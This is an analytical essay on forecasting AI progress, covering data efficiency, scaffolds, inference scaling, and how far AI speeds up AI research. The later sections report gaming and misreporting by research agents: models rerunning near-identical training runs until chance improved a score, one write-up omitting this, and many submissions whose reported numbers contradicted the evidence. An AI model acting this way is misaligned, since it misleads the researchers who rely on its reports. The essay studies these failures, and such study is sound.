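The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. That figure relies on extrapolating to infinity twice, but an actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Running many models for every answer takes a lot of compute, so Kim and colleagues also trained a single small model on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

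The reported gain was larger, 17.5-fold, for a model that had already finished pretraining and was learning mathematics. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. I would discount the 17.5-fold figure somewhat, because the model trained on more data used untuned settings. On the 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated data alone raised the score from 30.6% to 35.8%.

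Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further in *q0*. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, saving many versions during training and using each to help teach the next. They then combined the versions' predictions, giving more weight to the versions that helped most on text held back from training. After 256 passes over the data, a baseline recipe would need about 12 times as much text to match the result. After 960 passes, it would need 12.9 times as much, so nearly four times the training added less than a tenth to the gain.

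In these experiments, better algorithms and more compute made each other more valuable when data was scarce. Baron and colleagues found that, on 100 million tokens, earlier training recipes reached their best loss, 3.35, at about 10^19 FLOP and then got worse with more compute. By adjusting the training settings to the size of the run and adding ensembles, they reached 3.27 with the same compute and just under 3.20 with ten times as much. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) fits a formula in which, for any fixed dataset, models beyond a certain size get worse even with unlimited compute. But each fit describes a single training recipe, and Kim and colleagues avoided this decline by retuning theirs.

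None of these methods removes the data limit. If developers need twice as much text every year, a fivefold gain in data efficiency postpones the shortage by a little over two years, and a 13-fold gain by less than four. Training time can also become a constraint. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that reaching the best loss on repeated data can require an impractical number of training steps, which must run one after another. The experiments are also tiny by commercial standards, since 100 million tokens is 1/14,000 of Chinchilla's dataset. Kim and colleagues fitted curves that suggest the gain holds for larger datasets, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

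### Text and tasks that models generate

Models can also write training text, but a model trained only on other models' output can lose the rare cases in the original data and produce blander, more average text, a failure known as model collapse. Kim and colleagues avoided this by mixing generated text with the original 200 million tokens. A new 300-million-parameter model trained on the mixture did much better than the same-sized model that had written the text.

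Everything the new model learned still came from the same 200 million tokens. Like repetition and ensembling, synthetic text of this kind therefore uses compute to get more out of existing data, but it can't supply facts that the data lack.

An outside check can add information that was not in the training text. For example, a model can write a thousand versions of a program, and a computer can run tests on each to show which ones work. Chan and colleagues report that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from whether their own attempts succeed. More inference compute produces more of this data, as long as there are enough tasks of the right difficulty.

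Those tasks need environments to run in. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) describes companies building near-perfect copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon, along with browsers, terminals and file systems, and recording people using them. Chan and colleagues give no figure for how much each additional environment improves a model, so this source of improvement is hard to compare with the 5- and 13-fold gains above. But it has clearly become important. The Dwarkesh Podcast attributes many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning, which also makes the loss on web text a less complete guide to progress than before.

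Many useful skills have no quick automatic test. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where feedback may be slow, noisy or expensive. Developers can pay experts instead, and demand for their work is growing quickly. Yao reports that revenue at Snorkel AI, which sells specialist training data, rose 18-fold within a year. Software can help experts label more data in the same time. In one of Snorkel's projects, clinical specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center wrote eight rules for classifying patient records, then refined the labelling against 3,200 records hand-labelled by experts. The resulting model identified a patient's HER-2 type, a classification used in cancer treatment, with 93% accuracy. But each new specialty needs its own experts, and adding chips does not increase their number.

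### Whether algorithmic progress is mostly data progress

Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data, which the usual estimates of A include because they are residuals. The main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this to a larger dataset that much more closely matches the skills that benchmarks measure.

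Millidge bases this judgement on experience, without detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's experiment, described in the previous section, comes close to that test. Newer datasets produced about three times the gain of newer training recipes, which supports Millidge, at least for small models.

Three features of the experiment limit how far the result extends:

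- The test consisted mostly of easy multiple-choice questions. The Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, did worse on it than an older set of web pages. "Better" data here partly means data that resembles the test, which is also Millidge's point about Qwen3.
- Small models have little room for low-quality text, so they may benefit more from careful selection than large ones do.
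- Many improvements in model design exist to keep very large training runs stable, and a small experiment gives them no credit for that.

Data need not become a bottleneck if most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it lets models learn more from each token. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper for this view, but I don't think the historical fit can establish it. The fit's date-based multiplier on training text rises in the same way whether methods extract more from each token or developers choose better tokens. If Millidge is right that the cause is better tokens, the trend could stop when the supply of them runs out.

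Evidence from image recognition weighs against the optimistic view. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that new algorithms had mostly saved compute, not data. However, researchers may have had little reason to save data while it was plentiful. Kim and Mandal's results suggest that researchers can save a good deal of data when they try.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to a few inventions that work better at larger scale. Their explanation and Millidge's can both be true, because Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text, while Millidge is mainly concerned with scores on useful tasks. Data selection can raise those scores far more than it improves general prediction.

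If Millidge is even partly right, some of the growth in A came from better data, so a forecast that multiplies growth in A by a separate gain from data counts some progress twice. A forecast of a software intelligence explosion also has to include a source of data, because better code alone would not sustain A's past growth.

The answer differs by type of data. Automated researchers could speed up filtering. In a comment reported by Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt observed that many past improvements in datasets look like ones they could find by trial and error. But most of the datasets in that experiment are selections from the same web crawl, so faster filtering would also use up its gains sooner. Automatically checked tasks are a better candidate for sustained growth, because AI systems can attempt them, and perhaps help write them, without waiting for people. Data for skills that only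 experts can judge would grow much more slowly. Millidge's own timelines lengthened because covering every human skill through expert examples and hand-built environments would be extremely slow and expensive. That obstacle would shrink if training on checkable tasks also improved judgement in areas without automatic checks. Chan and colleagues regard how widely this training generalises as the key question about data.

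## What scaffolding and inference compute add to a trained model

Developers can improve a model after pretraining, without a larger training run, by giving it tools and better instructions, fine-tuning it on a small set of examples, or letting it use more inference compute on each answer. To find out whether these gains multiply with those from a better base model, researchers need a common unit, because points on a coding test don't convert into points on a mathematics test.

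Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as the unit. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which training compute would have had to grow to raise performance by the same amount. Measuring it takes four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and record its score.
2. Add the technique and record the new score.
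3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues searched published papers, rather than running their own experiments, for cases in which a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute gives a lower bound on the technique's gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20-fold.

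| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tools: Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | Unchanged |
| Prompting: chain of thought, which gets the model to reason step by step | About 9 on two mathematics tests | Up to 10× |
| Fine-tuning: InstructGPT, trained on examples and human ratings | More than 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other language tests | Unchanged |
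| Search: generate 100 solutions and submit the one that a second model rates highest | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 200× |
| Search: LATS, an agent that explores a tree of attempts | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80× |

Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning for them typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. But each figure applies to one kind of test, and gains can differ greatly between tests, as they did for InstructGPT. The measure also fails for many agents. For example, a language model without scaffolding can't operate a web browser, so no amount of extra training compute matches the scaffold that lets it do so.

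### Two fivefold gains

Suppose a better training recipe and a new scaffold are each worth a factor of 5 when a lab tests them separately. On the lab's benchmark, every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points, so either improvement alone raises the score from 50% to 57%. What the two do together depends on how they work:

- **25-fold (64%)** if they help in unrelated ways. The recipe might teach the model more facts while the scaffold lets it run code. A scaffold like this helps every model by a similar factor.
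- **8-fold (59%)** if they partly overlap, because the better model no longer makes some of the mistakes that the scaffold used to catch.
- **5-fold (57%)** if they fix the same mistakes. The new model has absorbed the skill that the scaffold supplied, and the scaffold adds nothing.

The total can also exceed 25-fold, because some scaffolds work only when the model is skilled enough to use them. For example, a model that can't follow a plan gains nothing from a program that makes it write one. Davidson and colleagues noted that chain of thought usually helps larger models more, but they measured each technique at only one scale, so they didn't establish how the gains change with scale.

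Telling these cases apart requires four scores (with neither improvement, each alone, and both) and many test questions. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) calculates that a test of 445 coding tasks would detect a 5-point difference between two scaffolds (roughly 64% versus 59%) about 80% of the time. With 45 tasks, even a 13-point difference would be detected only half the time. An interaction is even harder to detect because it is the difference between two noisy gains.

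### Crossing scaffolds with models

In 2026 several researchers tested multiple models, each under multiple scaffolds. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models under mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model a terminal and little else, and OpenCode, a full product with file-editing tools and long instructions. They also collected leaderboard scores for Claude models on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software bugs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gathered more scores on the same test. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models under three scaffolds on questions that require web searches and file reading.

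| What the scaffold added | Weaker model | Stronger model | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair, best scaffold over worst (*From Question Answering to Task Completion*) | 15.6 points (GPT-4o) | 2.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 5-fold |
| Bug repair, OpenHands over mini-SWE-agent (Hu and colleagues) | 13.6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.5 (Claude 4 Sonnet) | 8-fold |
| Harder bug repair, OpenCode over mini-SWE-agent (Hu and colleagues) | 6.0 (Qwen3-Max) | 2.7 (Qwen3.7-Max) | 8-fold |
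| Harder GAIA questions, three-role scaffold over a simple loop (Starace) | 19 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 28 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 25-fold or more |
| Writing whole programs, OpenCode over mini-SWE-agent (Hu and colleagues) | No consistent gain (older models) | 8.8 (Qwen3.7-Max) | More than 25-fold |

The last column is a loose comparison, since a point near the top of a test may take more compute to gain than a point in the middle. That doesn't explain the shrinking gain for Claude, though, because OpenHands raised the odds of a successful repair by 77% for the weaker model and by only 28% for the stronger one.

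How much a scaffold helps seems to depend more on the kind of task than on the strength of the model. Bug repair follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes a few functions, and Hu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained their models heavily on it. Writing a program from scratch can take tens of thousands of lines, and only the newest models consistently used the more complex scaffold well for that task. On harder bug repair, the OpenCode scaffold added little to DeepSeek-R1, more to the middle DeepSeek models, and almost nothing to V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without.

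Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. On the harder questions, the prediction failed for Anthropic's models. A scaffold that splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater raised Opus from 56% to 84%, but it gave Google's and OpenAI's leading models small gains that could be noise. Opus's 28-point gain leaves out runs that crashed because of a software fault at Anthropic's end, and counting those runs as failures halves it. The simple loop used for comparison also had different tools. For both reasons, the evidence that the scaffold helped Opus is stronger than the evidence for how much it helped.

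On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds did shrink with capability, from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. Haiku's worst scaffold was the one that made it write a plan and then carry it out, so the pattern is closer to a threshold, where a model must be capable enough to use a scaffold, than to absorption, where a stronger model already does what the scaffold would add.

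### Gains that belong to one pairing

Much of the interaction between scaffold and model is unrelated to the model's quality. Liu and Han ran seven models under Claude Code (Anthropic's coding product), OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold, while switching models changed it on 26%. No scaffold was best in every case.

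The exceptions went in opposite directions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it did not continue answers that hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks but by less than 2 on the rest. A lab that measured OpenCode's effect on one of these models and applied it to a forecast for the other would be wrong about whether OpenCode helps or hurts.

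*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports similar results for three models and three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Token use varied more across scaffolds than success did. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025), built from 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks, seems to contradict this. Using a later version of the data, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) found in *Just a Wrapper?* that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after accounting for price and benchmark. In some cases, changing the scaffold made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. They describe some scaffolds as a "rising tide" that helps every model, but found about as many that helped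 some models and hurt others. On GAIA, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what was compared. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues mainly compared specialist scaffolds with one general-purpose scaffold, while the coding studies compared mature products that all give the model a working terminal. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that the leaderboard did not pair every model with every scaffold or repeat each pairing equally often, so some of the apparent scaffold effect may come from which models ran under each scaffold. The coding results show that swapping one good scaffold for another adds little, but they can't show that scaffolding as a whole adds little, because none of those studies ran a model without a scaffold.

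A few scaffold changes help several models. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model's working memory to about 20,000 tokens and had the scaffold shorten old tool results as it filled up. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169, and the same change, with no retuning, helped three other models. This is the closest result to the 25-fold case, but the gain depends on a tight limit. When Hu and colleagues added a similar feature with room for 350,000 tokens, scores on whole-program tasks fell by 4 to 5 points, apparently because the shortened history had lost details the model still needed.

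Scaffold components also interact. For Qwen3.7-Max, better file tools added 4.6 points and specialised helper agents added 5.9, while a scaffold with every component added 7.4, less than those two gains combined. The full scaffold also included the memory feature, which did harm by itself, so the smaller total doesn't show that the two helpful components overlap. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) has better evidence that scaffolds can complement each other. Several models built scaffolds for the small model GPT-5.4-mini, and together these fixed 97% of its original errors, more than any single scaffold did. Getting the full gain would require knowing in advance which scaffold suits which question.

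### When the next model absorbs the scaffold

In March 2026, Anthropic described an example of absorption in its own scaffold for building whole applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its memory filled, so the scaffold periodically started a fresh copy with written notes from the last one. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so the engineers removed the restarts. With Opus 4.6 they also stopped dividing the work into short stages.

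They kept a separate agent that tested the finished application. It was unnecessary for tasks Opus 4.6 could already do reliably, but it still caught real faults in the hardest parts of a build. The better model had changed which tasks the scaffold helped with. This may be why scaffold gains shrink on routine bug repair and grow on whole programs.

METR found that elaborate scaffolds added little on its own tasks. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than a simple loop in about half (50.7%) of random resamplings of the results. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex scaffold beat METR's own in only 14.5%. People mostly use these products interactively, so autonomous tests may undervalue them. Scaffolds may also be improving slowly. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant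 gain on a fixed model, while its token use nearly doubled.

A model can absorb a scaffold by training on the scaffold's transcripts. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) considers two possible obstacles. The new model might have to be larger than the old one, or it might need more reasoning steps. If it needs more steps, the model gains the skill but still uses the extra inference compute. Absorption can also make a model dependent on its scaffold. Liu and Han cite models that lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them away from the scaffold they had trained on.

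When a new model absorbs a skill that a scaffold used to supply, the system performs as well as before. But a forecaster who credits the model with the skill and also multiplies by the scaffold's old gain counts that gain twice.

### Exchanging training for inference

Several of the techniques above work by spending more compute on each answer. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how much training compute this can replace. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, they found that 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could make up for about 10 times less training. As a formula, performance stays the same as long as

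T·I^h

stays the same, where T is training compute, I is inference compute per answer and h is between 0.5 and 1. At h = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in inference is worth a tenfold increase in training. Davidson and colleagues' figures imply similar values: about 0.95 for chain of thought, and at least 0.61 and 0.53 for the two search methods.

Newer data are roughly consistent with this. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, MIRI found that models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score (1.6 million rather than 111,300). MIRI puts the increase at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its token counts imply 1.2. Smaller models use less compute per token, so inference compute probably increased by less than the token count did.

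The gains from a better-trained model and longer thinking multiply, but only within a limited range. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* puts that range at a few orders of magnitude at most in many cases, and repeated attempts show why it ends. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and a computer can recognise a correct answer. The probability that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the model solves the problem in only 0.01% of attempts, that probability falls to about 1%, and reaching 63% takes ten thousand attempts. A better base model can therefore make each attempt a hundred times as likely to succeed. Once the model solves the problem every time, extra attempts don't help.

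Without a reliable way to check answers, more attempts also produce more wrong answers that look convincing. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows in a simplified mathematical model that extra inference beats extra training only if the judge that picks the answer is good and the task is easy enough. In long tasks, one early mistake can also ruin everything after it. Kapoor and Stroebl found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs. When METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, the model's time horizon barely changed.

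Developers who expect to use a lot of inference should also train differently. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) puts training and inference compute into one budget and chooses the model size, the amount of text and the number of attempts together. Halving a model's size halves the compute needed for each attempt, so it is best to train a small model on far more text than under the Chinchilla rule. This relieves a shortage of compute by using more data, which is also running short.

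### What reinforcement learning changed

Early chain-of-thought prompting got a model to reason at length without training it to do so. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that this training improved results on science and mathematics tests as much as roughly 10 times the pretraining compute would have, while probably adding less than 20% to training compute. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no gain.

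Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to separate the effects of better training and longer thinking, assuming that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. It took the gain with extended thinking switched off as the effect of training, then divided the total gain by it to get the effect of longer thinking. The two effects were about equal, so if the total gain is tenfold, each contributes a factor of about 3.2.

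Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so a tenfold increase in tokens was equivalent to only 2.4 to 3.2 times as much training compute, at or below the bottom of the 2023 range. Reinforcement learning may have improved the trade between inference and training compute mainly by letting a model keep making progress over a much longer chain of thought. The comparison can't confirm this because testing for an interaction requires four scores, and nobody measured the fourth, the older model's score with equally long thinking. The even split therefore doesn't show that either part would be equivalent to 3.2 times as much training compute without the other.

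Inference also costs money every time a model is used, while the cost of training is spread over all uses. Ord has argued that this makes progress through longer thinking a lasting economic burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the price of any given level of capability falls quickly, and that there is little data on scaling up reinforcement learning.

If a model doing AI research reaches expert level only by thinking ten times as long, a fixed stock of chips can run only a tenth as many copies of it, whether the copies work separately or a scaffold coordinates them. A gain in capability that comes from better training, with no increase in thinking time, does not reduce the number of copies. Cunningham and colleagues warn that capability and inference compute may be strong complements in research, in which case slow growth in inference compute would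 hold back even a much better model.

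## Amdahl's law and the parts of AI research that are not sped up

Better models and scaffolds make some research tasks much faster and leave others as slow as before. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole. Suppose a project takes a year, and a share f of that year goes on tasks that AI makes s times as fast. Those tasks now take f/s of a year and everything else still takes 1 − f, so the project speeds up by a factor of

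1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI speeds up a fraction f = 0.6 of a one-year project by a factor of s = 10, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 years, a speedup of about 2.2. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 0.4 years would remain, so the speedup would be only 2.5.

| Share of time on the faster tasks (f) | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | Unlimited s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
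| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Amdahl's law is the CES formula with ρ = −1, or σ = 0.5, if we treat the speeds of the two groups of tasks as the inputs and f as the weight on the faster group. The ceiling on the overall speedup is 1/(1 − f), so it depends only on the weight of the tasks that AI doesn't speed up.

### Faster arithmetic, slower memory

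Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. It also applies inside a single AI chip, which has to do arithmetic, fetch data from memory and exchange results with other chips. According to Nvidia's specifications, the B200, announced in 2024, does 7.2 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the A100 of 2020, but it reads from memory only 3.9 times as fast and communicates with neighbouring chips 3 times as fast.

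Suppose a job on the older chip spent 60% of its time on arithmetic, 25% on memory and 15% on communication. On the newer chip it would take 0.6/7.2 + 0.25/3.9 + 0.15/3, or about 0.20 of the original time, so it would run about 5.1 times as fast rather than 7.2 times. Arithmetic would then take 42% of the time, so a further improvement in arithmetic alone would speed up the job less than the last one did.

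Adding up the times assumes that the chip does one thing at a time, but it can fetch data while it calculates. If the activities overlap perfectly, the total time is just the time of the slowest one. The stricter minimum rule then replaces Amdahl's law, and speeding up any other activity saves no time.

Which activity is slowest depends on the job. To write one token, an ordinary language model has to read all its parameters from memory. Each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and needs about two operations, so the chip does about one operation for every byte it reads. In the time it takes to read one byte, the B200 could do about 280 operations and the A100 about 150. The B200 would have to write tokens for about 280 conversations at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. Training processes many tokens together, so it usually benefits more from faster arithmetic. Engineers can also reduce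 the amount of data to move by storing each parameter in fewer bits.

### A research project in four parts

The same calculation works for AI research. The shares and speedups in this table are illustrative.

| Part of the project | Share of time before | Speedup from AI | Time left, as a share of the original total | Share of time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | 40% | 10× | 4% | 8% |
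| Setting up and monitoring experiments | 20% | 3× | 7% | 13% |
| Waiting for results | 25% | None | 25% | 49% |
| Choosing directions and judging results | 15% | None | 15% | 30% |
| Whole project | 100% | 2.0× | 51% | 100% |

If AI now made coding instantaneous, the overall speedup would rise only from 2.0 to 2.1. Halving the wait for results would raise it to 2.6. The wait can be three months or more for a frontier training run, according to Chan and colleagues, and faster coding doesn't shorten a run that has already begun.

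Real research has more than four parts. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a list of more than sixty tasks done at a frontier AI company, grouped into six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate). Each task is rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same categories to sort OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents. Use grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

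### What the uplift figures count

Research uplift is the factor by which AI use raises the output of researchers or a research project. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) adds internal company data. The figures range from a loss to an eightfold gain, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Kind of evidence |
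|---|---|---|
| 19% more time per task | Experienced open-source programmers using the AI tools of early 2025 | Randomised trial by METR |
| 1.4× to 2× | Productivity of technical workers in early 2026 | Workers' own estimates, in a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues |
| About 4× | Output of Anthropic research staff using Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI | Median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 staff |
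| About 8× | Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | Company records |
| From 1% to 26% | Share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, March to August 2026 | Company measurement, cited by Chan and colleagues |
| 3.1 | Eight-hour days of agent work per day of human work at OpenAI, August 2026 | Company records |

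The tools have improved so much since the trial that it is now mainly of historical interest. But its participants believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down, which is a reason to be careful with every self-report in the table. Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey was weak evidence, because of the small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions poorly.

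Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless use the fourfold figure as an upper bound. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of the model that Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. If uplift rose from nothing to fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. They calculate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each point to add 15% to research effort. The real gap is probably wider, because the 9% applies to people's work, which is only one input to research.

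Estimates differ on how much a rise in staff output speeds up overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic as estimating that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times the one it observed, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, guesses that about 5-fold would be enough, and puts the figure implied by another group's forecasting model at around 8. Under Amdahl's law, these estimates correspond to fairly similar values of f. A 40-fold uplift doubles the pace if f is 51%, an 8-fold uplift if f is 57%, and a 5-fold uplift if f is 63%. When the target is close to the maximum speedup that f allows, a small change in f greatly changes the uplift needed to reach it.

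METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) avoids the conversion by looking at how fast the models improve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but including other developers' models in the analysis lowered the estimate to 1.4.

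*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same report.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level, Amdahl's law puts f at 44% or more, however fast AI does its share. This lower bound is uncertain because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and because progress on well-specified tasks may have sped up more than progress on everything else.

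### Strong engineering, weak research

Tests of whole research projects suggest which tasks make up the slow share. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, chips for experiments and $3,000 of model use. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

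The agents did all the engineering except for fixing a fault in the scaffold, which people had to do. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' own but went wrong by discarding promising hypotheses after small, weak tests and rarely returning to them. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults the human experts later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much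 the same way. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew AI had written the work, but the graders didn't regard either decision as close.

A test with a clearer target gave a similar result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method, with 3,000 GPU-hours each. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% at equal training time, because it slowed training down. Fable's method gave no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still fell short of the human method's gain, so the models had trouble carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it.

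People then had to work out what the models had actually achieved. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable's write-up mentioned this only in passing and Sol's left it out. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on 15 open research problems and found similar faults on a larger scale. None of the 135 submissions passed strict grading. In 90 of them the paper didn't match the code, and in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence. Under looser grading, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 53% of its submissions, twice the share of the next best agent.

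Checking AI's work is a task that the simple form of Amdahl's law omits. If it takes a share v of the project's original time, the speedup becomes

1/((1 − f) + f/s + v)

With f = 0.6, s = 10 and v = 0.1, the speedup is 1.8, compared with 2.2 when v = 0. v can also increase as the agents produce more output, unless a computer can do the checking.

AI has far outperformed people on some research tasks with measurable results. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also gave agents an open safety problem in which a weak model has to supervise a stronger one, and scored methods by how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision they closed. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed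 97% in 800 hours of combined work. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

The evidence on models' judgement in research is mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had models propose the next step without seeing what followed. Another model, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's proposal to the human's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

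How much this matters depends on how much of frontier AI development is open-ended. Anthropic argues that great new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work is open-ended. If Anthropic is right, f could become very large before AI has good research judgement. METR's estimate of a doubled pace gives this view some support, because agents were still failing at open-ended projects at the time.

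### Why code grows faster than progress

An eightfold rise in merged code can accompany a much smaller rise in research output. If writing code took 30% of a project's time and AI made the coding eight times as fast, the whole project would speed up by a factor of 1.36.

Even that would be too generous, because the extra lines are worth less than the old ones. When code takes less effort to write, engineers ask for code that was not worth writing before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. But nobody had planned to spend four years on it, so the benefit to the company was probably far smaller than that of four years of planned work. Redwood Research used this reasoning in October 2025 to guess that engineers would become less than twice as productive even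 if AI wrote 90% of the code. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in its poll by asking about projects that staff would have worked on anyway, which may be one reason the poll's figure is 4 and not 8.

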